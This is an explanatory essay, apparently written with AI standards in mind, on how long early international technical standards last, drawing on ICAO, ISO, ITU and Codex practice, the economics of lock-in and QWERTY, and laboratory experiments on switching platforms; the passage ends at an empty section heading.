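# How long early international technical standards last, and what that implies for AI standards

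## International standards bodies and the meaning of lock-in

An international technical standard is a document in which the members of an international body agree how to build, measure, describe or manage something. Such standards let a telephone call cross a border and an aircraft land at an airport its crew has never seen. Standards bodies revise many of them repeatedly, but some of the choices in them have outlasted the equipment the drafters had in mind.

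How long early technical standards last matters now because governments and companies are writing the first standards for artificial intelligence. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on older international bodies as possible models for AI, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that new norms are easier to shape than established ones are to disrupt, so early organisations will have prolonged effects. She also advises governments not to treat their early efforts as final products, since most international organisations widen their powers over time. Her first point is a reason to take great care over the opening text, but her second is a reason to get something down and fix it later. Which is wiser depends on how long first choices last and how hard they are to undo.

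### What standards do

A bank card fits a cash machine in almost any country because an international standard fixes its size at 85.60 by 53.98 millimetres. This is an interface standard, which lets things from different makers work together. A measurement standard sets out how to obtain a number, so that laboratories can follow one method of testing a sunscreen's protection factor on volunteers' skin. Other standards define a word. Under the international food standard for honey, producers may not call a product honey if they have added another ingredient. A safety limit sets a threshold that a product must not cross, such as the maximum of 15 micrograms of aflatoxin, a mould poison, in a kilogram of peanuts bound for processing. A management standard describes how an organisation should run itself. A factory's ISO 9001 certificate covers its procedures for controlling quality and does not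 guarantee that any particular product is good.

Many standards do several of these jobs at once (the honey standard also caps the water content). The distinction still matters because the pressure to keep a standard unchanged differs by job. Each user of an interface benefits when others use the same one, which economists call a network effect, and a user who switches alone loses that benefit. A country can tighten its own limit on mould in peanuts without waiting for others, although its suppliers may object. Interface choices would therefore probably last longer than safety limits, but this is a guess to check against cases. It could be wrong, for example, because a safety limit may be written into a hundred national laws, which would make it hard to change.

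### Four bodies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began with the telegraph and now deals with telephone networks, radio frequencies and video coding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets standards for most industrial products, from screw threads to shipping containers. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the United Nations' food and health agencies, writes food standards. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for flight between countries.

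| Body | Founding | Members | How it adopts a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 1865, as the International Telegraph Union | More than 190 states; companies and universities join in the technical work | Mostly by consensus in expert groups; states decide on texts with regulatory consequences |
| ISO | 1947 | Some 170 national standards bodies, one per country | Consensus in committee, then a ballot: at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
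| Codex | 1963 | Nearly 190, including the European Union | Consensus where possible, otherwise a majority of votes cast |
| ICAO | Treaty signed 1944; permanent body from 1947 | 193 states | Two-thirds of the Council, unless a majority of all member states then disapproves |

In the ITU, Codex and ICAO, the voting members are governments (plus the European Union in Codex). ISO's members are standards institutes, some of which are government departments and others private associations, as in the United States. ISO's definition of consensus requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity, but it still gives weight to a large firm or country that has invested in the existing choice and wants to keep it.

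ICAO's standing executive, the Council, had 21 seats under the 1944 text and now has 40. ICAO announced the latest enlargement, from 36 seats, in June 2026, and *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members* (Gibertini, 2026) reported the election of the four additional states that November.

### Voluntary standards and the duty to notify

ISO cannot require anyone to follow its standards. They acquire force when a buyer writes them into a contract or a parliament refers to them in a law. Most ITU standards, called Recommendations, work the same way, but the ITU also maintains the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds states on the use of radio frequencies. Codex texts are also recommendations to governments, but a 1995 trade agreement made them a reference point in disputes over food imports.

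ICAO, by contrast, adopts standards under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, in which states undertake to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. The standards cover subjects from radio aids to log books. After the Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, it sends the text to every member state. States don't have to ratify the standard, which takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of states register disapproval in the meantime.

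Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks it necessary to have a different rule, but the state must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. When ICAO amends an existing standard, a state that does not adjust its own rules has sixty days to give notice or to indicate what it intends to do. The Council passes this information on to all the other states.

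A country that does not respond to a new standard therefore has no obligation under it if it comes from ISO, but has a duty to comply if it comes from ICAO. ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, a history of these texts, dates this arrangement to the start of the permanent organisation in April 1947.

The duty to notify differences applies only to texts labelled "Standard". The Council noted in *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper for ICAO's Assembly, that states need not notify differences from "Recommended Practices". The duty also does not cover the Procedures for Air Navigation Services, although ICAO requires states to publish significant differences from all three kinds of text in their national flight-information manuals. The high seas are the one place where states cannot opt out, because ICAO's rules of the air apply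 there under Article 12.

ICAO also cannot enforce its standards itself. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, in the aviation chapter of the Microsoft collection, write that enforcement comes from what states do to one another. Under Article 33 of the Convention, a state must recognise foreign airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them at least meet ICAO's minimum. The United States also audits other countries' compliance. In May 2021 its aviation regulator downgraded Mexico after such an audit. Mexican airlines kept their existing American services but could not add new ones, and American airlines could not sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The restrictions lasted until September 2023.

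A standard's legal force alone is a poor guide to how hard the standard is to leave. A voluntary standard can be as hard to leave as a binding one. For example, a manufacturer is free to make bank cards a centimetre wider, but would sell very few of them. A government, meanwhile, can depart from a nominally binding ICAO standard by filing a notice, at least if its airlines can accept the consequences.

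### Lock-in and the terms around it

A first-round choice is a technical decision that appears in the first international standard on a subject, such as the eight-foot width of the shipping container. Once people start to build on such a choice, it gains an installed base, which is the equipment, software, training and rules that depend on it. The container's installed base includes ships, cranes, lorries and railway wagons. A user's switching cost is what that user must spend to move to another standard.

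Lock-in is a state in which a choice persists because leaving it is costly or needs many parties to move together. A haulier with a new fleet of lorries, for example, may be unable to afford another. A rich port might willingly pay for cranes that lift wider containers, but the cranes would stand idle until shipowners, hauliers and other ports had changed as well. Economists have built formal models of both problems. Path dependence is a broader term that covers any influence of earlier decisions on which later ones are possible or affordable. A country's choice of railway gauge may affect where its towns grow without locking anyone into anything.

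The Chicago Convention set out in advance how the burden of new standards would fall on the installed base of aircraft designs and licensed personnel. Article 41 exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if the maker submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. Article 42 exempts personnel who obtained their licences before, or within a year after, the adoption of the first standard for their job, but the exemption ends for anyone whose licence is still valid five years after adoption. Old aircraft designs could therefore stay under the old rules indefinitely, while pilots and mechanics eventually had to meet the new ones.

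A standard can specify too much or too little, and a single document can do both in different places. Over-specification means fixing more detail than the purpose needs, which blocks later change or variety. The sunscreen test would over-specify if it named one manufacturer's lamp, because any lamp with the right spectrum would do. Under-specification means leaving open something that has to be common, so that users diverge or their results cannot be compared. The test would under-specify if it did not fix how thickly to spread the cream, because a thicker layer protects better and each laboratory would get its own number.

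Standards can also be design-based, prescribing how to make a thing, or performance-based, prescribing what it must achieve. For example, a design-based rule might require a fire door to be made of oak five centimetres thick, while a performance-based rule might require it to hold back a fire for thirty minutes. An inspector can check the oak door with a ruler, but the rule excludes any better material invented later. The thirty-minute rule allows new materials but requires a fire test, and that test may itself become hard to change because every manufacturer has designed its doors to pass it. ICAO's aircraft noise standards are performance-based because they set maximum noise levels and leave the engineering to manufacturers.

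Performance-based standards are probably better for many purposes, but an interface standard has to give dimensions or formats at some point. If it required only that a card "fits conveniently in most machines", manufacturers would not know what size to make the card or the slot. Detail is over-specification only when the standard could serve its purpose without it.

### Three meanings of "it lasted"

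People who say that a standard has lasted may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

People who say that a standard is locked in may mean that the document is still in force. But individual provisions can be much newer than the document. The Chicago Convention has been in force since April 1947, and amendments have nearly doubled the size of its Council.

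People who say a standard has lasted may mean that a technical choice has survived many revisions. The size of bank cards, for example, has stayed the same through several editions of the standard. Someone who looked only at the date of the current edition would think the choice was recent. This mistake is the reverse of the one with the Convention, and both are easy to make when working from a catalogue of standards.

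Lock-in can also mean that a choice has survived although a better one is available and worth switching to. This is the claim that gives lock-in its bad name, and it is by far the hardest to establish. In 1986, for example, the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's counterpart for electrical goods, published a design for a single worldwide plug. Very few countries took it up; South Africa did, and Brazil adopted a modified version. The old national plugs have persisted, and lock-in is a good explanation, but keeping them is not necessarily a mistake. If a new plug would save a country's residents ten million dollars a year in adapters and inconvenience, and replacing the sockets would cost several billion, keeping the old plug is sensible.

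To show that an old standard is wasteful, one must identify an alternative that existed at the time and performed better in actual use, and give a reason to think the gain would have exceeded the whole cost of switching, including the years of running old and new equipment side by side. Few accounts of bad old standards do both. Even when they do, the original drafters may not be at fault, because a choice that was right when they made it can become wasteful fifty years later.

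### Three questions for comparing cases

Telegraph rules, food limits and aircraft radios have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. How long did the first-round choice last? What did changing it cost, and who paid? Did the first text specify too much or too little?

The best evidence of how long a technical choice lasted is a series of dated editions that shows when it appeared and when it was removed. Evidence of practice is also needed, because equipment may follow an old rule long after the committee has dropped it, and a rule may stay in the text when no one uses it any more. In aviation, the notices that states file under Article 38 show where national practice departs from the text. If a choice is still in use, its current age is only a minimum for how long it will have lasted.

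Changing a standard has at least two costs, and histories of standards tend to record the smaller one, the meetings and votes needed to change the text. Changing the installed base requires new equipment and retraining, and often a long period of running two systems at once. Budgets and the accounts of firms that had to convert are good evidence of these costs. Forecasts by parties to the dispute are weaker evidence, because opponents of a change have reason to make it look expensive. Exemptions help show who paid. Where a rule exempts existing equipment, as Article 41 does, makers and buyers of later designs bear most of the burden of the new requirement, and everyone else has to work with a mix of old and new equipment.

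Even the difficulty of changing a rule's wording depends greatly on which document contains it. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in the 19 technical annexes to the Convention, and says that adopting one usually takes about two years from the first proposal. Amending the Convention itself requires a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the member states. States signed the protocol for the latest enlargement of the Council in October 2016, and it took effect in June 2026, when ICAO received the 128th ratification. *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), ICAO's own edition of the treaty, records slower examples. The Assembly voted in September 1977 to add Russian to the languages in which the text is authentic, and the amendment took effect in August 1999. None of these changes required anyone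 to replace equipment. A technical detail in the treaty would have been very hard to correct, but the drafters of 1944 put most such details in the annexes.

Whether a first text fixed too much or too little is the hardest of the three questions to judge, because hindsight makes drafters' mistakes seem more avoidable than they were. The text should be judged against the standard's purpose and what its drafters could reasonably have known. Signs of over-specification include later amendments that remove detail, repeated requests for waivers, and a documented case of someone being unable to use a workable improvement. Signs of under-specification include products that meet the standard but don't work together, and countries adding their own supplements to fill the same gap. A cluster of Article 38 notices against one standard is ambiguous. It might mean that the standard contains needless detail,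 or that the detail is necessary and poorer states cannot yet afford to comply. Distinguishing the two requires checking which states filed the notices and whether they withdrew them once they had the money and staff to comply.

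## Economic and political models of why standards persist

In the 1980s, economists began to model why standards persist. Their models make different assumptions about users, but most rely on the same mechanism, which a small example can show.

### A better standard that nobody adopts

Suppose a hundred firms exchange documents in an old format. Over the format's life, each firm gets a benefit of 10 from the format itself plus 0.1 for every firm that uses it, for a total of 20. A new format would give each user 14 plus the same 0.1 per firm, so each firm would get 24 if all hundred switched.

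A firm that switches alone gets only 14.1, so it loses almost 6. Once ten firms have switched, those that stayed get 19 each, and an eleventh firm would get only 15.1 by switching. Switching becomes worthwhile once 30 firms have done it, because the remaining firms then get 17 each and the next one to switch gets 17.1. Every further switch makes the new format more attractive to the rest. If fewer than 30 have switched, those firms would do better to go back.

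Switching usually costs something as well, and the cost changes both the tipping point and the value of getting past it.

| Switching cost per firm | Firms that must move before the next one gains | Net gain per firm if all hundred move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | 45 | 1 |
| 5 | 55 | −1 |

At a cost of 3, all the firms would gain slightly by moving together. At a cost of 5, each would end up with 19 instead of 20, so staying put is efficient. There is still a tipping point, though. If 55 firms moved by mistake, or because a large customer insisted, the others would follow and all 100 would be worse off than before. Network effects can therefore lead users to abandon a good standard as well as keep them in a bad one.

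### Users who wait for each other

The firms would all switch to the new format if they decided one after another, in full view, and each knew everyone's payoffs. Even at a cost of 3, the first firm would switch because it could work out that the other ninety-nine would follow. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in the mid-1980s that uncertainty about other firms' preferences can prevent this. A firm that mildly favours the new format, but does not know what the others think of it, will switch once enough others have but won't go first. If every firm is in this position, none of them switches. Experimenters have since tested this kind of waiting in the laboratory.

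Farrell and Saloner also studied users who can switch only gradually, for example as their old equipment wears out. The early movers suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, which can stop a worthwhile change. They called this "excess inertia". But if the new standard wins, users still on the old one are stranded. The early movers have no reason to consider that loss, so a change that isn't worthwhile can also go ahead, which is called "excess momentum". Sellers can exploit both effects. A supplier that announces a product before it is ready may persuade buyers to wait, and a temporary price cut may keep a newcomer out permanently.

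One remedy is a committee, whose members negotiate before anyone has made an irrevocable choice. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) contrasts this with market leadership, in which one party commits itself and hopes that others will follow. In the example, a committee would let each firm promise to move if at least 45 others did. This works only if the members keep their promises, and since ISO's standards are voluntary, a firm may still reasonably wait to see who buys the new equipment.

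### How an early lead becomes permanent

In the example, the old format already has all the users. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models how a technology gets into that position. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order as their old equipment wears out. Each buyer chooses the technology that offers the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. A technology's payoff rises with the number of people who have already chosen it.

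Suppose, using numbers like those above, that a buyer gets 4 extra from its favourite and 0.1 for each earlier adopter. Buyers who prefer A will keep choosing it until B is more than forty adoptions ahead, when B's larger following outweighs their preference and everyone buys B from then on. Until one side gets that far ahead, each purchase is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction. One side will eventually get far enough ahead, after about 1,700 purchases on average, and chance decides which. If each earlier adopter counted for 0.4 instead of 0.1, a lead of more than ten would be enough, and the contest would last only about 120 purchases on average. Strong network effects therefore shorten the period in which anyone can still influence the result.

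After that point the gap between the two technologies' payoffs keeps widening, so a small subsidy to the losing one has no effect. Arthur concluded that a government that clearly favours one technology should support it from the start, but he warned that it may be hard to know which one deserves support.

The model requires that buyers can't wait, that nobody owns either technology, and that the benefits of adoption keep rising. Arthur noted that both technologies may survive if those benefits level off. He also assumed that a buyer's payoff does not depend on who adopts later, which is unrealistic for standards with network effects. He expected that taking account of the future would usually strengthen lock-in, because a belief that one standard will win can be self-fulfilling. The published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*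 (Arthur, 1989), reported that rational expectations about other people's choices can have this effect.

After presenting the model, Arthur made a remark that is probably more useful to a standards committee than the model itself. He wrote that the most common real case fits none of his versions of the model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and related machinery have adapted to it. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN, the American colour television system and the narrow gauge of British railways. International committees deliberate at length and rarely choose by chance, so their more likely failure is to make a sound choice that stays in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

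### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous case in this literature is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington more or less finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon had designs without typebars, which did not need the layout. One alternative, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that could spell more than 70 percent of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

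David explained this by three features of the business that emerged once people learned to type by touch. First, machines and typists had to match, so a keyboard was worth more if many typists knew it. Second, each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each additional machine made QWERTY training more attractive to typists. Third, typists could not easily unlearn the layout they knew. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so the makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY. The most expensive part of an installed base to convert may therefore be what people have learned, and those people may not be represented on the committee that sets the standard.

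In his formal argument, David assumed that employers cared only about which layout typists knew, and that typists decided in random order which layout to learn, based partly on the machines in use. If the advantage of the larger system grows without limit, one layout eventually takes the whole market, though not necessarily the best one.

David went further and called QWERTY the "wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which typists retrained on a layout patented by August Dvorak, and the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. David argued that employers did not rush to retrain their typists, despite this quick return, because a typist could take the new skill to another employer, so no single firm had much reason to pay for it.

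### Does persistence prove a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both this account of QWERTY and the lesson drawn from it. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reviewed the evidence from typing experiments and found almost none that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. If they are right, QWERTY is a good example of a standard persisting but poor evidence that inferior standards persist.

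Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally to treating persistence as proof of market failure. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguished three situations that people tend to confuse. An early choice may have lasting effects and do no harm. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or it may be "remediable", meaning that a better and feasible alternative exists, or existed at the time, and people failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only remediable error shows that markets fail, and that writers often support claims of it with evidence of the two milder situations.

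For the hundred firms, staying with the old format is right if the switching cost is 5 and wasteful if it is 3. In both cases, an observer sees them using a format that is worse than the new one. The observer can't tell whether staying is wasteful without knowing the switching cost.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that the wasteful case would last. Someone who owned the new format could promise to compensate the pioneers if the other firms failed to follow. If the firms believed the promise, they would all move, and the owner would never have to pay. They made a similar point about a table in Arthur's 1989 article, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B's payoff is higher once many people use it. Buyers who knew these payoffs and expected a large market would choose B at once. If payoffs depended only on earlier adopters, everyone would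 rather go last, and it is unclear why anyone would start. Harmful lock-in therefore requires someone to know that B is better but be unable to profit from knowing it.

The history of video recorders supported their case. Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived in the summer of 1977 with a longer recording time and outsold Betamax within months. Betamax's early lead had given it only a small installed base, which did little to protect it against a rival with a feature that buyers wanted.

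David's own reply, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, was that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics presumed and usually quite different. His 1985 definition of the term did not imply that the outcome is bad. That clarification is fair, but critics who thought he was alleging a mistake could point to his phrase "wrong system".

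A stronger reply is that Arthur assumed nobody owned the technologies, which is close to true of many international standards. Nobody owns the size of a bank card, for example, so no owner could subsidise a better size. Companies may hold patents on parts of a standard, but an owner's subsidy, which worked for video recorders, is a less available remedy when the text is open to everyone.

Another reply is that Liebowitz and Margolis counted the cost of organising a change like any other cost. Suppose the hundred firms would gain 1 each by switching, 100 in total, but bringing them together would cost 150. Keeping the old format would then be efficient. But if a standards body could organise the move for 50, keeping the old format would be a remediable error. Whether the old format is efficient therefore depends on which institutions exist, so its efficiency can't be used to show that those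 institutions make no difference.

Finally, some of the people affected may not be present yet. If switching costs each firm 5 and brings a gain of 4, the hundred existing firms are right to stay as long as no others will ever join them. If another hundred will join, the change still costs 500 but brings a gain of 4 to each of two hundred firms, or 800, so it is worth making. However, half of the firms that would benefit don't exist yet and can't contribute to the cost. This problem is especially likely with standards for a young technology.

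### When states disagree about whose standard to use

So far all the firms have preferred the same new format, but governments often prefer different ones. The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that when states set international rules on communications, they are often competing over how the benefits are distributed. They may agree that they need a common arrangement but disagree about whose to adopt. Many arrangements would leave every state better off than having none, and the relative power of the states strongly influences which one they get.

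Suppose that two blocs of fifty firms each have their own format, that a format pays each firm using it 10 + 0.1n, where n is the number of firms using it, and that switching costs each firm 3. With separate formats, every firm gets 15. If one bloc switches to the other's format, its firms get 17 after switching costs, and the other bloc's firms get 20. Both blocs gain, but each would prefer the other to switch, and they may hold out for years. If switching cost 7, the two blocs together would still gain, but the firms that switched would get only 13. Their bloc would refuse unless the other bloc paid it to switch. Digital telephony kept two coding laws, one mainly North American and one mainly European, after a dispute of this kind.

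Once one side has given way, the settlement can last without further use of power. The firms that moved have already borne the switching cost of 3 and now get 20 like everyone else. Going back as a bloc would return them to 15 and cost them another 3. A standard may therefore reflect the balance of power at the time of its adoption long after that balance has shifted. Krasner's argument explains who wins better than it explains how long the resulting standard lasts, which requires the economists' concept of an installed base. His argument also applies less to safety limits, which a country can tighten alone.

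### Weak early rules and stronger copies

David Collingridge described the general problem of timing, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Rabitz).

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, turned this dilemma into a theory of what governments do at the international level. His argument has four steps:

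1. When a technology is new, governments are unsure what it will do, and only a few countries have it. Both make agreement hard, so the first international rules are weak.
2. As the technology spreads and people learn more about it, stronger agreements become possible.
3. Meanwhile the technology becomes entangled with industries, infrastructure, habits and laws, and with the weak early rules themselves.
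4. When governments finally adopt binding rules, they mostly give legal force to the earlier ones and leave the content much as it was.

His example of the start of this process is synthetic biology, the redesign of living things. Countries with little of the technology have asked for protection from its risks or a share in its benefits. The United States has resisted international rules that would weaken its companies' intellectual property or impose onerous risk assessments. The result so far is non-binding texts, such as World Health Organization guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes.

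The case fits, but uncertainty doesn't always prevent agreement. A government that doesn't know whose firms will succeed has less reason to fight over whose design becomes the standard. In the example of the two blocs, agreement would be easiest before either had fifty firms to protect. The research Rabitz cites on the harm done by uncertainty covers subjects such as climate change, monetary policy and nanotechnology, where the problem is more than a choice between compatible designs. The effect of concentration is also ambiguous. Rabitz acknowledges a long tradition of research on how a few powerful states can create rules that benefit everyone, although he thinks it applies more clearly outside technology. For an interface standard, one dominant producer may publish its design and let the others follow.

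The claim that agreement gets easier with time rests mainly on nuclear power. Four countries built the first pressurised water reactors in the 1950s, and 32 countries had working reactors in 2024. Reactors are less concentrated than they were, but China, France and the United States still have half of them. Governments have also learned that waste is hard to store and that engineers can't eliminate the risk of accidents. Such knowledge can make agreement harder, because a country that discovers how exposed it is to its neighbour's reactors has a new reason to object to them.

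Rabitz's best evidence that new treaties copy existing rules comes from the response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which left most of the rules' content in place. Within a year of the disaster, governments adopted treaties on notification and emergency assistance that largely gave legal form to existing non-binding rules and practices. The Convention on Nuclear Safety did the same for technical safety provisions in 1994.

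The cause of the copying is less certain. Rabitz attributes it to lock-in, citing scholars who think a better regime would have stronger monitoring and review. But governments could let in more inspectors without rebuilding any reactors, so the switching cost in the economists' sense seems small. They may have refused inspection to guard their sovereignty, or because, as one of the scholars he cites argues, the nuclear industry's preferences shaped the rules. Rabitz's idea of lock-in is broad enough to include such interests, which makes it hard to distinguish from the disagreement between states that his theory predicts will fade. An old guideline could also have been copied because it was good.

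Rabitz illustrates his theory with two technologies and doesn't claim that every case will follow the pattern. The theory is also about regulating risks and benefits, which is only part of what standards bodies do. The part that applies best to standards is its account of how the wording of an early voluntary text ends up in a later binding one. The drafters of a guideline may accept loose or provisional language because nobody has to follow it, then find the same language in a treaty twenty years later. Rabitz sees the conditions for weak early rules in AI, where uncertainty is deep and most research happens in a few places. In a shorter account of his argument, he concludes that international action on technology will "quite often" come too early or too late.

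### Waiting for knowledge while the installed base grows

Whether to set a standard now or later is a choice under uncertainty, which the numbers from the example can illustrate. Suppose a committee must choose between two formats for a hundred firms. One will prove better by 4 per firm, but the committee can't yet tell which, so if it chooses now, it has an even chance of being wrong. When correcting a mistake costs 3 per firm and the firms can coordinate, the expected loss from choosing now is 1.5 per firm. When correction costs 5, the firms will keep the worse format, and the expected loss is 2. When correction costs only 0.5, the expected loss falls to 0.25.

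If a year's delay would reveal the better format, the delay is worth at most those figures, and the committee should wait only if a year without a common standard costs each firm less. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when correcting a wrong choice is more expensive. If the firms cannot coordinate a switch, the expected loss at a switching cost of 3 rises from 1.5 to 2, so the choice also depends on how well the standards body organises changes.

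All of this assumes that the firms build nothing while they wait. If they start using one of the formats, many may have committed to the worse one before the committee learns which is better. A formal body that delays its decision therefore doesn't keep the choice open when a de facto standard is spreading.

The size of the installed base can matter even if no individual firm finds it expensive to switch. With forty firms on the old format and no switching cost, a single firm gains by moving alone, because it gets a benefit of 14.1 instead of 14. With a hundred firms, 30 have to move before another firm gains by switching, and with a thousand, 480 do. The new format is better by 4 per firm in each case, but moving a larger installed base takes far more coordination.

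Waiting is hard to recommend because knowledge about a standard often comes from its use, which also builds the installed base. This is why Collingridge's dilemma is so hard to escape. But knowledge and the installed base don't have to grow at the same rate. A committee can learn a good deal from a trial while few firms depend on the result. In the example, the forty firms in a trial could still correct a mistake themselves, but if it were discovered after a thousand firms had adopted the format, almost half would have to switch before the rest had a reason to follow.

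## Laboratory experiments on moving to a better standard

The dispute over QWERTY is hard to settle because nobody can rerun the typewriter market, and the evidence that another keyboard was better is weak. Laboratory experiments can avoid both problems. Experimenters pay each participant according to what that person and the rest of the group choose, and they set the payments so that one option is better. They also decide how long the worse option is the only one available, and they can repeat the experiment with new groups.

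### Sixty contests that the better platform won

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested whether an inferior platform can win because a head start leads people to expect it to. A platform here is anything people must share to deal with each other, such as a marketplace or a file format. Eighty participants played in groups of four, and each contest lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five periods. In each of the remaining ten, everyone chose between two platforms.

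The game is easier to follow as a market with two sellers and two buyers, though the participants saw neutral labels. The table gives one seller's earnings per period in one version of the game, after the platform's fee. A buyer's earnings follow the same pattern.

| Who else is on the seller's platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only the other seller | 1 | 1 |
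| One buyer | 7 | 5 |
| One buyer and the other seller | 4 | 2 |
| Both buyers | 10 | 8 |
| Everyone | 9 | 7 |

If all four participants are on the worse platform, each earns 7, and anyone who leaves alone drops to 1. A group could therefore stay there indefinitely, even though everyone would earn 9 on the better platform, but no group did in sixty contests. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reported that a better platform with a higher fee took four periods to reach 90 percent of the market. When the better platform had the head start, the worse newcomer attracted some users for two periods and then lost them.

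Hossain and Morgan concluded that getting stuck on an inferior platform is more a worry for theorists than a problem in real markets. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agreed that the theory should probably be abandoned, but made an exception for inefficient languages, which are hard to leave. This exception is large because David's explanation of QWERTY also depended on a skill that people could not easily unlearn.

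Participants in the experiment had nothing to unlearn when they switched. A pioneer who moved alone lost 6 in that period, and if the others followed, the extra 2 per period made up for it within three periods. The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) objected on similar grounds, pointing out that each adoption in Arthur's model raises a technology's payoff for everyone who comes later, whereas five periods of monopoly left the payoffs in the table unchanged. The same four people were also present throughout, so no newcomer had to choose between a large network and a small one. A second seller on a platform makes the first one worse off, whereas a typist isn't usually harmed when other people learn the same keyboard.

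Bozzo was less convincing when he said the game has a single equilibrium, because all four players staying on the worse platform is also an equilibrium. In this game, five periods of habit and expectation could not keep players on that platform, but the experiment did not test whether an installed base could.

*Experimental Evidence on Product Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (2003) reported an experiment in which buyers arrived in two stages. When one technology had gained a strong network in the first stage, more than 80 percent of second-stage buyers chose it, even though it usually cost more. This shows how strongly an existing network attracts newcomers. It doesn't show that they chose badly, because a larger network can be worth a higher price.

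### A payoff that should not have mattered

In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment with the original software and 108 students at a Norwegian business school. With the original payoffs, they got the same result. After some early confusion, the better platform's share stayed above 80 percent. They then changed one payoff for some of the groups, so that a seller alone with both buyers on the worse platform earned 19 instead of 8.

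In theory this should make no difference. A seller in that position already did best by staying, since 8 is more than the 1 available on the other platform. The position also can't last, because the two buyers earn only 2 each and the other seller earns 1, and each of them would gain by moving. All four players still do best together on the better platform.

With the new number, however, the better platform's share fell below 30 percent. The table shows its average share over the ten free-choice periods in a session's last contest, calculated from each group's results.

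| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 93% | 24% |
| Better | 99% | 51% |

Heggedal and Helland explain the collapse by a simple kind of learning, in which people repeat choices that have earned them a lot. A seller who once earned 19 on the worse platform made more in that period than in two periods of 9 on the better one, and so had a reason to try the worse platform again. When several players do this, the group never settles on one platform. In their statistical analysis, a player's past earnings from each platform strongly predicted the next choice.

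The usual explanation for such failures is risk. People may avoid the better option because they lose more if the others don't choose it. There is good evidence that this matters in general. In *Technology Adoption in Markets with Network Effects*, Keser, Suleymanova and Wey (2012) found that players responded both to the higher payoff from agreeing on the better technology and to the risk of choosing it when others did not. But risk can't explain the collapse here, because the better platform was still the safer choice after the change, by the standard theoretical measure. Coordination also broke down when Heggedal and Helland made a similar change to a second set of payoffs, where the worse platform did become the safer one.

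The head start also mattered, contrary to Hossain and Morgan's finding. Starting on the worse platform lowered a player's chance of choosing the better one by about 11 percentage points with the raised payoff and 9 with the original payoffs, though the second estimate is less certain. Each cell of the table comes from only four or five groups, and the platforms with the head start differed in their fees as well as their quality. Heggedal and Helland found no sign elsewhere in their data that the fees mattered.

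These results do not show lock-in, because the groups that failed to reach the better platform did not settle on the worse one either. With the raised payoff, 27 percent of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. The nearest equivalent for standards is a market in which a few firms can briefly make exceptional profits from an old format, and their attempts to do so keep everyone else from settling on a new one.

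### Users who want different things

In these games all the players would be better off on the same platform. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) looked at whether two platforms could survive side by side. Kellogg Insight's account of the research, *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), reported that nearly all the markets, which had four or eight players, ended up on one platform, even when the two were identical. Both platforms survived only when each suited a different group of users and that advantage substantially outweighed the difference in quality.

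This result gives some hope that mild national preferences will give way to a common standard. But the players could switch for free, whereas in the earlier example of two blocs, the bloc that gave way had to pay to convert. Two standards can therefore probably coexist more easily than the experiment suggests.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

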